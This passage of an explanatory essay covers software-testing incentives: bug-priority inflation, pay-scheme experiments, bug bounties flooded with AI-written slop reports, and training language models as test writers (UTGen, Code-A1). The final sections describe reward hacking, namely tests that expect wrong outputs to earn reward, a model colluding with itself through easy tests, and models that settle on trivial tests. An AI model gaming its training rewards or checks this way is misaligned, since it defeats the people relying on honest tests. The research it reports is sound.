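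Understated priorities were almost as common, with 15 per cent of respondents reporting them as frequent and 65 per cent as occasional. Some may have been deliberate, as when teams moved 1,200 bugs out of the most urgent category. But honest mistakes and disagreements would produce errors in both directions, so they probably explain some of the overstated priorities too. Half thought wrong priorities had little effect on their daily work, and 31 per cent thought the effect was significant.

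A made-up example shows why exaggeration can spread. Two testers, Ann and Ben, each file ten bug reports a week, of which three are truly urgent. The developers can fix ten bugs a week. They start with those marked urgent and choose among them at random if there are more than ten.

| Who exaggerates | Ann's bugs fixed | Ben's bugs fixed | Truly urgent bugs fixed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 6 |
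| Ann marks all of hers urgent | 7.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Both mark everything urgent | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Ann gains by exaggerating, and Ben can then recover his share only by doing the same. They end up with as many fixes as when both were honest, but half of the truly urgent bugs go unfixed.

Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues simulated a larger version of this game. They took strategies for setting priorities from 42,620 reports in the Apache open-source projects' tracker, and scored each simulated reporter on how many of their bugs got fixed and on the priorities they had claimed. They then looked for equilibria, sets of strategies in which no reporter could do better by switching alone. When reporters set their own priorities, every reporter was dishonest in equilibrium.

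Many teams try to prevent this by having a triage group check the labels. In the simulation, everyone still exaggerated, whether the group caught half of the false labels or 90 per cent. This is probably because the group only corrected the labels, so testers lost nothing when they were caught and still gained when a false label got through. Triage also slowed the work down.

The remedy that did work in the simulation, "assessor-throttling", adds a penalty. After fixing a bug, the developer gives it a priority. If the reporter's label was different, the reporter loses reputation and their later bugs wait longer. With a penalty of 20 per cent, honest labelling was the only equilibrium. The team resolved 97 per cent of high-priority tasks, 69 per cent better than when it relied on the reporters' labels.

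Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues call the process immune to priority inflation, but this immunity depends on developers judging priorities fairly. Unlike the simulated developers, a developer whose manager judges him by the bugs in his code would have a motive to call an honest tester's urgent bug minor. Doing so would improve his record and push the tester's next reports down the queue.

### Programmers who know the goal

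Experiments on goals predate experiments on pay. In the 1974 study that Kaner cites, Weinberg and Schulman had five teams write the same program and gave each a different goal. The goals were to use the least memory, write the fewest statements, finish in the least time, write the clearest program and produce the clearest output. Four teams came first on their own goal and the other came second. No team did well on everything, and the team that used the least memory took the longest.

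If the goals had made no difference, each team would have had a one in five chance of coming first on its own goal. Four or more of the five would have done so less than 1 per cent of the time, assuming the rankings were independent. So the result was probably not luck, even with only one team per goal. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, reports that Weinberg's work from 1972 had already found a significant correlation between programmers' performance and the objectives they are told to optimise.

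In *The Impact of Goals on Software Project Management* (1999), Abdel-Hamid, Sengupta and Swett had managers run a simulated software project. They gave some managers goals for cost and schedule, and others goals for quality and schedule. Those with a quality goal hired more staff late in the project and assigned a larger share of them to quality assurance. Their projects ended with higher quality and higher cost than the other group's.

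These experiments support Austin's claim that people move their effort towards whatever their employer asks for, but they do not test his claim that this can leave the employer worse off. A team told to save memory can succeed only by writing a program that uses less memory, whereas a tester can raise her bug count without testing any better. The experimenters also gave people goals without tying a bonus to a number that stood in for the goal.

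### An experiment with three pay schemes

Bershadskyy and colleagues did use money. They recruited 67 people, mostly students, at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and assigned them at random to three groups. Each participant read a short Java program for sorting and searching and ticked the lines that seemed to contain a bug. The researchers had planted three bugs by making small changes to working code. Participants knew that the program misbehaved but not how many bugs it had, and they could stop whenever they liked. Before starting, they saw the formula for their own pay:

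- *flat pay:* €30;
- *team pay:* €25, plus €2.50 × the average number of bugs found by the people in the session;
- *all-bugs bonus:* €20, plus €30 for finding all three bugs, minus €0.20 per minute and €1 per line marked.

Team pay imitates the combination that survey respondents most often preferred, a fixed wage with a bonus for the company's results. The all-bugs bonus represents unpaid work on open-source software, where a volunteer values a finished job but could spend the time on something else. The charge for each marked line stops people from marking every line to collect the €30.

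The researchers measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of both missed bugs and false alarms:

F1 = (2 × bugs found) / (2 × bugs found + false alarms + bugs missed)

Suppose a 40-line program contains three bugs. A participant marks four lines, and two of them contain bugs. She has found two bugs, raised two false alarms and missed one bug, so her score is 4 / (4 + 2 + 1), or about 0.57. Someone who marks every line finds all three bugs but raises 37 false alarms, and scores 6/43, or about 0.14. Participants did not know that the researchers would use this score.

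| | Flat pay | Team pay | All-bugs bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| Average F1 score | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Average time | 16 min 22 s | 20 min 39 s | 12 min 25 s |
| Average earnings | €30.00 | €26.74 | €14.61 |

Bershadskyy and colleagues predicted that people on flat pay would do worst, but they did best, though none of the differences in F1 score was statistically significant. The p-values for the two comparisons with flat pay were about 0.9, but they don't show that the schemes had the same effect, because the researchers apparently tested only whether flat pay did worse. A test in the other direction would have given values of roughly 0.1, which is a weak hint that flat pay did better.

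With so few people, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of more than 1.16 standard deviations. A difference that large means that the average person in the better group beats about 88 per cent of the worse group, and few bonuses could be expected to have that much effect. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation with the same strict test, the researchers would have needed more than a hundred people in each group. They wrote before the results came in that they were unlikely to find significant differences.

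### Why the bonuses may not have helped

The all-bugs bonus gave most people a good reason to leave early. A participant who left after one minute without marking a line would have earned €19.80. Staying for 12 minutes and marking three lines cost another €5.20, which was worth paying only if the chance of winning the €30 bonus was above about 17 per cent. Only two of the 67 participants (3 per cent) found all three bugs. Someone who found two bugs in 12 minutes with no false alarms would have earned €15.60, less than for leaving after one minute. People in this group found 0.59 bugs on average and earned about €5 less than they would have by leaving after a minute.

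They finished about eight minutes sooner than the team-pay group, the only statistically significant difference in time. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that people shift effort towards what affects their pay, in this case speed.

Team pay gave people almost no financial reason to look for bugs. In a session of ten, each extra bug a person found raised the average by 0.1 and everyone's pay by 25 cents. Bershadskyy and colleagues also describe the bonus as depending on the *other* participants' performance, in which case finding a bug earned the finder nothing. Yet the team-pay group worked longest. The researchers suggest social pressure as the reason, and there were some signs that people in this group felt more worry and distress.

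The extra time did not obviously help them. Across all the participants, those who stayed longer tended to score higher. When the researchers adjusted for time, the gap between the all-bugs group and the flat-pay group fell from 0.14 to 0.05, but the gap between the team-pay group and the flat-pay group grew from 0.15 to 0.21. So haste might explain the low score under the all-bugs bonus, but something else, possibly chance, must explain the low score under team pay. The researchers added time to the analysis after seeing the data, so this is only a hypothesis for another experiment to test.

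Members of the flat-pay group could have collected €30 after a minute, but on average they stayed for more than 16. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue for a fixed wage on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus, and these people did. But a quarter of an hour in a laboratory is a weaker test of that assumption than years of testing the same product.

### The scheme that nobody tested

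None of the three groups received a payment to each person for each bug, which is what Kaner warned against. A fourth group could have been offered, for example, €20 plus €5 for every bug found, with no charge for false alarms. This was close to what 12 of the 30 survey respondents wanted. Bershadskyy and colleagues left it out because they based team pay on the most popular *combination* of payments, and the respondents who wanted a bonus for their own work had combined it with other things in many different ways.

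Even with that group, the experiment would have missed much of what happens in the case reports. All three planted bugs counted equally, so participants could not neglect a serious bug for several trivial ones, nor could they split one bug into several reports. The researchers knew the right answers, as real employers seldom do, so nobody could argue that a bug was "by design". The closest field evidence on individual payments is about people outside the company. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) found that Google received more reports of high-value bugs after it raised its rewards in July 2024.

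Collusion is harder to study in a laboratory. The experiment had no developers who could gain or lose from a report, so participants had nobody to collude with. A researcher could add developers by pairing people up, having one write code and the other test it, and varying what each earns per bug. Pairs might start planting bugs within an afternoon if $10 each is enough to tempt them. Deals to hide bugs depend on partners working together repeatedly, so the researcher would have to run many rounds without announcing which was the last.

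Even then, the pairs would be near-strangers who knew a researcher was recording what they did. Finding no hidden bugs after 20 rounds would therefore be weak evidence about colleagues who have shared an office for five years.

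## Bug bounties and paid crowd testing

Many people outside the laboratory already earn money for each bug they find, the scheme that Bershadskyy and colleagues left out. A bug bounty is a public offer to pay outsiders for reports of bugs, usually security flaws. Companies often run bounties through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which takes in the reports and handles the payments. Crowd-testing platforms similarly hire outsiders for more ordinary testing.

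### Rules for paying strangers

The officer in the Defect Black Market paid people who could write a bug and then claim a reward for it. A typical bounty differs from his scheme in four ways, each of which leaves some room to cheat.

| Rule | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The finder did not write the code | Planting a bug and then reporting it | A deal with someone who does write the code |
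| The buyer judges each report | Earning money from false or trivial reports | For hunters, sending in long shots; for the buyer, rejecting good reports |
| Only the first report of a flaw earns anything | Copying or repeating a report | For hunters, splitting one flaw into reports that look different; for the buyer, falsely calling a report a duplicate |
| The price depends on severity | Ignoring serious flaws in favour of easy ones | For hunters, exaggerating severity; for the buyer, understating it |

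Bounties can rise steeply enough with severity to change which bugs people look for. In July 2026 GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, set its public rates at $250 for a low-severity flaw, $2,000 for medium, $5,000 for high and $10,000 for critical. The 40-fold difference between low and critical would be more than enough to make hard bugs the better choice for the tester with 40 hours.

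The same price list gives GitHub a reason to underrate the flaws reported to it. Rating a critical flaw "high" saves $5,000, and rejecting it saves $10,000. But GitHub needs hunters to come back, and those who feel cheated can work for another company or sell a flaw to criminals. GitHub used to advertise a range of payments for each severity level. It now states a single figure, which leaves less to argue about, but GitHub still decides the severity.

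*Incentivizing Deep Fixes in Software Economies* (Rao, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) describes several other platforms that handle the buyer's side differently. Bugcrowd's clients pay only for valid flaws, however long the hunters searched. Topcoder, whose tasks include testing and bug fixes, runs contests with cash awards for the best solution, so competitors have little reason to pad their submissions. At Bountify, a small site for coding tasks, clients pay when they post a task, and the money goes to charity if they accept none of the answers, so they cannot save money by rejecting good work. The paper describes these rules but does not measure how often people on either side cheat.

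### A reward that grows until someone claims it

A company that offers a bounty seldom knows how hard its remaining bugs are to find, so it cannot easily set a price. Schechter (2002), in *How to Buy Better Testing*, proposed raising the price over time. As Ozment (2004) explains in *Bug Auctions*, the reward would start low and rise steadily until somebody reported a new bug, then drop back to its starting value. Only the first person to report a bug would get paid, and a lesser bug would earn a fraction of the current reward.

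Suppose the reward starts at $100 and rises by $1 an hour. A tester who reports a cosmetic fault after ten hours earns $11, a tenth of the full reward. The reward then resets to $100, and if nobody reports anything for two weeks, it reaches $436.

A tester who has found a bug must decide how long to hold out for more. Let R be the current reward for her bug, g the hourly rise and q the chance in any hour that someone else reports the same bug. Waiting another hour gains her about g and costs her, on average, about q × R. She should therefore wait only while

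R < g / q

If the chance is 0.5 per cent an hour, she waits until the reward reaches about $200. If the bug is so obvious that the chance is 5 per cent, the threshold is $20, which is below the starting price, so she reports it at once. The company gets its easiest bugs first and cheaply. Reports of other bugs also reset the reward, which gives her another reason not to wait. Knuth's doubling reward for errors in TeX created the same choice.

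The company can also forecast its costs. If it offers the reward for T hours and testers report n bugs, it pays at most about g × T + n × R₀, where g is the hourly increase in the reward and R₀ is the starting reward. If the reward starts at $100 and rises by $1 an hour, a year with 50 bugs costs no more than $8,760 + $5,000, or $13,760.

Schechter added protections for both sides. A neutral third party would judge the reports, so the company could not falsely call one a duplicate or understate its severity. Because the judge would know the product less well than the company does, each report would have to include a program that exploits the flaw. Testers might also pay a small fee per report to discourage frivolous ones.

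*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) treats the unclaimed reward as a public measure of security, because it suggests how much an attacker would have to spend to find a way in. Ozment points out that customers may draw the opposite conclusion. A company that pays for flaws will announce and fix more of them, while a rival that pays for none can boast that nobody has found any, so the count can make the more careful company look worse, as with Kaner's testers.

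### Deals that an auction would invite

Ozment thought Schechter had dismissed some forms of cheating too easily. The most serious is a deal in which an engineer plants a subtle flaw and an outside tester reports it. Requiring finders to be outsiders does not prevent this. At GitHub's public rates, a planted critical flaw would give the pair $10,000 to share, compared with $20 at Damon's company. If they had a 1 per cent chance of being caught, only a penalty worth about $1 million would deter a pair with no conscience. Ozment suggested legal penalties, pay that depends on the quality of an engineer's code, and sting operations in which security staff pose as corrupt testers. He doubted these would remove the risk entirely, but noted that a competitor could bribe an engineer to plant a flaw even without a bounty.

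Testers might also agree to hold back reports until the price rises. Ozment proposes keeping the number of testers secret, so that no group could be sure it included everyone. A tester could also report a flaw, collect the reward and then sell the flaw to criminals, who could use it until the company released a fix. Ozment would withhold part of the payment if attackers used the flaw before the fix came out. This would give the company a reason to release an attack itself and save the money, though he thinks the damage to its reputation would cost more.

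A company could also cheat by having a friend report a bug it already knew about when the reward grew large, which would reset the reward. Ozment wants the third party to hold the promised money from the start, and otherwise relies on the company's concern for its reputation.

These were predictions, and Ozment describes no actual case. In July 2022 HackerOne disclosed a simpler insider fraud. An employee had read reports meant for the company's customers and sent some of the same flaws to those customers under another name, collecting a few bounties. The employee planted no flaws and needed no partner. The third party that Schechter wanted as a safeguard sees flaws before anyone has repaired them, so it has to be trustworthy itself.

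### Paying for repairs that last

Rao and colleagues examine bounties for the people who fix bugs. A shallow fix hides the reported symptom, while a deep fix removes the cause. If each report has its own bounty, a programmer can earn more from a series of shallow fixes than from one deep fix, much as a tester can earn more by splitting one report into several.

Their remedy is to pay in instalments. If a later, deeper fix also cures the bug that an earlier fix addressed, it replaces the earlier fix, and the remaining payments go to the second programmer. Suppose a fix earns $100 a month for nine months. If someone submits a deeper fix after two months, the first programmer keeps $200 and the second gets the remaining $700, on top of any reward for the new bug. To decide which fix is deeper, the platform combines the new fix with past versions of the program and tests which of the reported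 bugs disappear, so nobody has to read the code.

In simulations, paying in instalments encouraged deeper fixes, and passing on the unpaid money worked even better. Rao and colleagues were surprised that single payments could also produce deep fixes, but only when rewards were low and users waited a long time. The simulated programmers could not tamper with the tests, but real ones might, since Hoffman's teams rewrote expected results to match known bugs.

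### Fewer finds after launch

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied what hunters did with real money at stake. They collected the dates and amounts of rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, which had opened its platform in December 2013. A typical programme had a burst of finds within weeks of its launch, followed by a long decline in which the weekly number fell roughly in proportion to

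1 / t^0.4

where t is the number of weeks since the launch. By week 10 the rate is about 40 per cent of what it was in week 1, and by week 100 about 16 per cent. There were exceptions. Twitter's rate stayed almost constant, and the social network VKontakte had its peak months after launch.

Programmes with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. Individual hunters seldom found many flaws in one program. Maillart and colleagues measured expected pay by multiplying the total reward for reaching a given number of bugs in a programme by how often hunters got that far. On this measure, a hunter's tenth bug in the same programme was worth about a third as much as the first, even though later bugs tended to pay more each. Across all programmes, the tenth was worth about one and a half times the first. Hunters therefore had good reason to move to another programme once they had found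 the flaws that suited their skills.

Many bug hunters seem to have moved to new programmes as they launched. In the simplest regression by Maillart and colleagues, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. Older programmes lost fewer reports than younger ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The data are observational and do not include the hours that hunters spent, so the decline could reflect scarcer bugs, less effort or both. They also cover only rewarded bugs, so they cannot show how many false or duplicate reports the companies had to read.

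### When reports became cheap

Paying nothing for a bad report does not make it free to read. A hunter gains on average from sending a report whenever

p × B > c

where p is the chance that the buyer accepts it, B is the bounty and c is the cost of producing it. A report with a 1 per cent chance at $2,000 is worth $20. That would not repay an afternoon's work, but it easily repays a few minutes with a language model. If the buyer needs an hour to check each report, it spends 99 hours on false ones for every real flaw.

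The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received many such reports during 2025. According to the Linux news site LWN, their leader, Daniel Stenberg, asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned people, but they could return the next day with new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project then ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. In its official notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

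Less than two weeks later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, wrote that fewer reports were arriving, though some were still "AI slop", the usual term for careless machine-made text. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reports that by April slop was no longer a problem. The project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, nearly all written with some help from AI. Of these reports, 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood of slop.

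The junk reports vanished after curl stopped paying bounties, but better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement. The tools were improving quickly, and when Stenberg asked other projects about the trend, people from more than 20 of them, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they saw it too. Those projects had not all just cancelled a bounty. Curl's move from HackerOne to GitHub and back within those weeks may also have affected the reports it received.

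Programmes that still paid had more trouble with junk reports. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false alarms or low-quality findings. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April.

Google runs a bug bounty programme for the open-source software it publishes, such as the Go programming language. Its reward table offered $500 to $7,500 for faults in the code of its flagship projects. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting these reports. Google attributed this to a large rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

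The contrast between curl and Google is consistent with the idea that money attracts bad reports, since curl had stopped paying and Google had not. But the evidence is weak, because Google gave no counts and its statement is about automated submissions, while Stenberg's percentage covers everything curl received.

### Real flaws in the flood

AI tools were finding real bugs in curl even while its maintainers struggled with slop. When the bounty closed, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to mjtsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. By May, he estimated that three AI scanning tools had prompted 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of these were for vulnerabilities serious enough to publish.

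The tools are better at finding bugs than at rating their severity. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model produced a report on curl with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug, and found that the other three were behaviour already described in the manual. The report also listed about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. In another batch of 45 findings from an AI scanner, Stenberg counted five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three that were not bugs, and one completely wrong finding whose advice, if followed, would have created the weakness it reported.

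Of the 45 findings, 41 were real bugs, a very good result for a tester, but a security bounty would have paid for only five. A bounty hunter with the same list has a reason to present the other 36 as vulnerabilities. Stenberg finds it "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a problem, and his team could quickly rate over 90 per cent of recent submissions below "high" severity.

In May Stenberg thought the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. In September Luna Tong of Anthropic, using the company's new scanner for open-source software, reported one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. Under rare conditions, it let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. A package that reproduced the whole attack helped the maintainers confirm the flaw within hours, and they brought their next release forward by two weeks. By Stenberg's count,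 that release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google praised AI for finding bugs* that Google's AI agent PageBreak has found more than 500 flaws of one common type in the company's web applications.

Good reports can overwhelm a small team too. Stenberg wrote that in the spring curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he was spending almost all his time on them. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could rest.

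Many of the reports also overlap. Stenberg receives duplicates that match in such detail that he doubts people could have written them independently. Ozment pointed out in 2004 that testers who search in similar ways tend to find the same flaws. If ten hunters run the same model on the same code and find the same flaw, the buyer reads ten good reports and pays for one, and the other nine hunters earn nothing even though they did nothing wrong.

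### Deposits, reputation, proof and no pay

Schechter's filing fee bears directly on the problem of cheap reports. A refundable deposit would be easier on good hunters, who would lose it only when the buyer rejected a report. With a deposit of D, the average gain from a report becomes

p × B − c − (1 − p) × D

A hunter with a 1 per cent chance at $2,000 gains $19 on average if the report costs $1 to produce. A $25 deposit, forfeited if the report is rejected, turns that gain into an average loss of $5.75. A hunter with a 50 per cent chance gives up only $12.50 of an expected $1,000. But a buyer that kept the deposits would earn $25 from each rejection on top of the bounty it saved, so somebody else would have to hold them. A deposit also shuts out newcomers who cannot afford one.

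GitHub instead limits hunters whose HackerOne record falls below a threshold to four initial reports while they establish themselves, so a wild guess uses up one of their few chances. Curl's experience with bans suggests that people could get around this limit by opening more accounts. Someone with ten accounts may get 40 chances.

GitHub also moved its best rates to an invitation-only programme, under the slogan that hunters earn more "by submitting better". It cut public payments by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Invited hunters receive $1,000 for a low-severity flaw, $7,500 for medium, $20,000 for high and at least $30,000 for critical. To qualify, a hunter needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Seven low findings earn $1,750 in total at public rates and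 one critical earns $10,000, but either is enough to qualify, so a hunter near the threshold has a new reason to split a minor flaw into several reports.

Maillart and colleagues would probably have advised against relying on a select group. They recommended that programmes focus on recruiting new hunters rather than keeping successful ones, because each person brings different skills and soon runs out of bugs that suit them. When they gave that advice, adding a hunter seldom brought in a hundred more reports. GitHub has kept its public programme open partly to find hunters for its private one.

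Requiring proof deals most directly with invented flaws. According to CSO Online (2026), Google began in March 2026 to demand stronger evidence for some reports, such as a crash reproduced in its automated testing service or a repair the project had already accepted. GitHub asked for working demonstrations, according to daily.dev. A demonstration can show that a fault exists, but not necessarily that it matters. Google had also been receiving reports of genuine coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run. It closed that part of the programme about six months after tightening the rules.

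Google now encourages bug hunters working on Chrome and Android to suggest fixes, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that it also favours kinds of flaw that are harder for AI tools to find. These changes make sense if finding a flaw has become easy but deciding what to do about it has not. Google will need to revise the second policy often as the tools improve.

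Curl went furthest by paying nothing for reports, but people still compete for credit. Each confirmed flaw gets a number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the project names its finder. Each CVE entry also creates work for the maintainers and for everyone who has to install the fix. Stenberg has said that he aims to reject more reports of flaws that pose no danger to real users, so a project that pays no bounties can still have a reason to turn reports down. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can challenge its severity ratings but attackers can also read the reports.

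A reporter who disagrees can also appeal to MITRE, the organisation that oversees the catalogue. One reporter appealed in February 2026 over a bug that curl had fixed in December but considered too improbable to deserve a number. MITRE asked the project for its reasons three times and ruled in curl's favour in June.

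## Training experiments that reward models for tests that code fails

Reports that took little effort to write overwhelmed several bounty programmes because someone had to read each one to see whether it was useful. Unit tests are quicker to judge because a computer can run them. Researchers have used this to train language models as testers, rewarding a model when code fails the tests it writes.

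The simplest reward of this kind gives one point for every test that the code fails, so it also rewards invalid tests. The table shows this reward applied to the earlier function `larger`.

| Test | Points against the correct function | Points against a faulty one that always returns the first number |
|---|---|---|
| `larger(3, 7) == 7` | 0 | 1 |
| `larger(7, 3) == 7` | 0 | 0 |
| `larger(3, 7) == 999` | 1 | 1 |

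A model whose tests always expected an output of 999 would get full marks against both functions without reading either. If a second model were then trained to write code that passes these tests, it would lose points for correct programs.

The four training experiments below all checked expected outputs against a reference solution, so none of them rewarded a model simply for writing a test that code fails. They show what models learn when tests with wrong expected outputs earn no reward, but not how soon a model would discover that trick if it worked.

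### Harder inputs, wrong answers

Models also write invalid tests without being rewarded for them, because the right answer can be hard to work out. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that should return the next palindrome above a given number. A faulty version works only for multiples of ten. A test that expects 121 from the input 120 is valid but misses the fault, while a test that expects 131 from 123 catches it. The model has to find an input like 123 and then work out the answer without a correct program to run.

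Prasad and colleagues tried several models on 170 faulty programs. The faults were subtle, as each program passed between 50 and 95 per cent of its tests. In one condition, the models wrote tests from a description of the task. In another, they also saw the faulty program and had to try to write tests that it would fail. The first two columns of figures show the results for a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The last column shows the results for the same model after training with UTGen, the method Prasad and colleagues developed.

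| Share of tests | Description only | Told to break the code | After UTGen training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input exposes the fault | 26.3% | 39.8% | 42.0% |
| Expected output is right | 57.3% | 40.8% | 58.0% |
| Both | 13.5% | 14.7% | 20.2% |

Telling the model to break the code produced many more inputs that exposed the fault, but the model got the expected output wrong more often. The share of tests that had both a fault-exposing input and the correct expected output hardly changed. Inputs that expose a subtle fault tend to be unusual cases, for which the correct output is harder to work out.

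This trade-off did not always appear in stronger models. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the instruction more than doubled the share of inputs that exposed the fault, and the expected outputs became slightly more accurate. Still, only a third of GPT-4o's tests had both an input that exposed the fault and a correct expected output. All the models in these training experiments are weak by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates are poor evidence of what current models would do.

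UTGen trains models to imitate examples and does not use a reward. To make the examples, Prasad and colleagues had a model introduce faults into correct programs and kept the inputs on which the correct and faulty versions gave different results. They took each expected output from the correct version and added an explanation of how to reach it. The wrong outputs in the first two columns were therefore mistakes, not a result of rewarding tests that fail.

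A test that expects the wrong answer by mistake can still do harm, because another model using it to repair code may break something that worked. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues had the test-writing model predict each output eight times and kept a test only if more than half of the predictions agreed. When they removed this vote, the share of 325 faulty programs that the smaller Qwen2.5 repaired fell from 37.5 to 26.2 per cent.

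### How Code-A1 trains a coder and a tester

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, trained two separate models, one to write code and one to test it. They kept them apart to prevent self-collusion, in which a single model makes its tests easy so that its own code will pass. Both models began as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder and trained on 9,688 hard programming questions, each with a reference solution. For every question, training went through these steps:

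1. The code model writes eight candidate programs.
2. The test model reads the question and one candidate, then writes five tests meant to break it. It produces eight such sets for each candidate.
3. A scoring program runs the function call from each test on the reference solution. It discards calls that crash and exact repeats within a set.
4. If a test's expected output is wrong, the scoring program replaces it with the reference solution's output and keeps the test.
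5. The scoring program runs the candidates on the corrected tests, and on a store of tests that earlier candidates failed.
6. The training procedure adjusts the code model to pass more tests, and the test model to write valid tests that the candidates fail.

The fourth step keeps the test model from earning a reward by expecting 999. The corrected test expects 7, which the correct function returns, so the model gains no credit for difficulty and loses credit for validity. Wang and colleagues required exactly five tests so that the model could not submit a single safe test or a large number of guesses.

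The Mistake Book stores each test that a candidate has failed. Each further failure raises the test's count, each pass lowers it, and the test is removed when its count reaches zero. The code model's reward averages its results on stored and new tests, so it cannot score well by fixing new bugs while reintroducing old ones.

### What the test model earns

The test model's reward has two parts:

reward = α × V + (1 − α) × D

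V is validity, the share of the five tests that run, do not repeat another test and have the right expected output. D is difficulty, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much validity matters. Let H be the share of stored tests that the candidate passes and N the share of new tests that it passes. Then

D = (H − N + 1) / 2

If the question has no stored tests yet, D is simply 1 − N.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the candidate passes 80 per cent of the stored tests. The test model writes five tests, of which three are valid, one has a wrong expected output and one is an exact repeat, so V is 3/5, or 0.6. The scoring program corrects the wrong output and discards the repeat. The candidate passes two of the four remaining tests, so N is 0.5 and D is (0.8 − 0.5 + 1) / 2, or 0.65. The reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 0.625.

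Five easy tests would have earned more. If all five are valid and the candidate passes them all, V is 1, D is 0.4 and the reward is 0.7. When the scoring program keeps all five tests, each valid test adds 0.10 to the reward and each failure adds 0.05. A hard test that the candidate is certain to fail if the expected output is correct therefore earns more than an easy test only if the model can predict that output more than half the time. Before the store contains any tests for a question, each failure adds 0.10, so the hard test never earns less than the easy one.

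The reward therefore encourages the model to be cautious when it is unsure of its answers. That may be sensible, because outside training there is usually no reference solution to correct them.

### Mutation score

To judge the tests, Wang and colleagues needed a measure that did not depend on how buggy the code model happened to be. They used the mutation score, the share of deliberately altered versions of a program that the tests catch. The altered versions are called mutants:

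mutation score = 100 × (mutants that fail at least one test) / (all mutants)

The function `larger` might have four mutants. One returns the smaller number, one always returns the first number, one always returns the second, and one uses "greater than or equal to" where the original uses "greater than". The test that expects 7 from 3 and 7 catches the first two, for a score of 50 per cent. Adding a test that expects 7 from 7 and 3 catches the third and raises the score to 75 per cent. No valid test can catch the fourth, because when the two numbers are equal, returning either one gives the same result.

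Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is easier to calculate but shows less about whether the tests catch faults. The first test runs every line of `larger`, so its coverage is 100 per cent although it misses a real fault. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study at Meta in which many of the tests that engineers accepted improved the mutation score considerably without increasing line coverage.

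The benchmark calculates mutation scores from valid tests only, so a model could score well with a few good tests among many invalid ones. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied the mutation score by test accuracy, the percentage of tests that are valid. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a combined score of 7.14 per cent (27.05 per cent × 26.41 per cent).

### Which parts of Code-A1 mattered

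Wang and colleagues also trained versions of this model with one part of the method missing.

| Version of the test model | Test accuracy | Mutation score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.29 | 22.30 | 3.63 |
| Imitation of existing tests only | 14.76 | 29.45 | 4.35 |
| Full Code-A1, α = 0.5 | 27.05 | 26.41 | 7.14 |
| No predicted outputs | 11.18 | 21.72 | 2.43 |
| No view of the candidate program | 23.77 | 23.52 | 5.59 |
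| No store of past failures | 25.50 | 27.41 | 6.99 |

Wang and colleagues credit the contest between the two models with finding patterns that reveal bugs, but most of the improvement was in accuracy, which rose by two thirds. The mutation score rose by less than a fifth, and the model that only imitated existing tests scored higher on it than the full version. Accuracy also improved more than the mutation score in the 7-billion-parameter model. Training seems to have made these models better at predicting what correct code returns, and only slightly better at choosing inputs that faulty code gets wrong.

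When α was 0, the reward counted only difficulty, and the combined score was 3.94, hardly better than before training. The trick with 999 was not the cause, because the scoring program still corrected wrong outputs, but this also left the model with no reason to get them right. Wang and colleagues found that its answers became more random and that it hit on difficult tests by chance. When α was 1, the reward counted only validity. The model settled on trivial tests, and the code model received inflated rewards for passing them.

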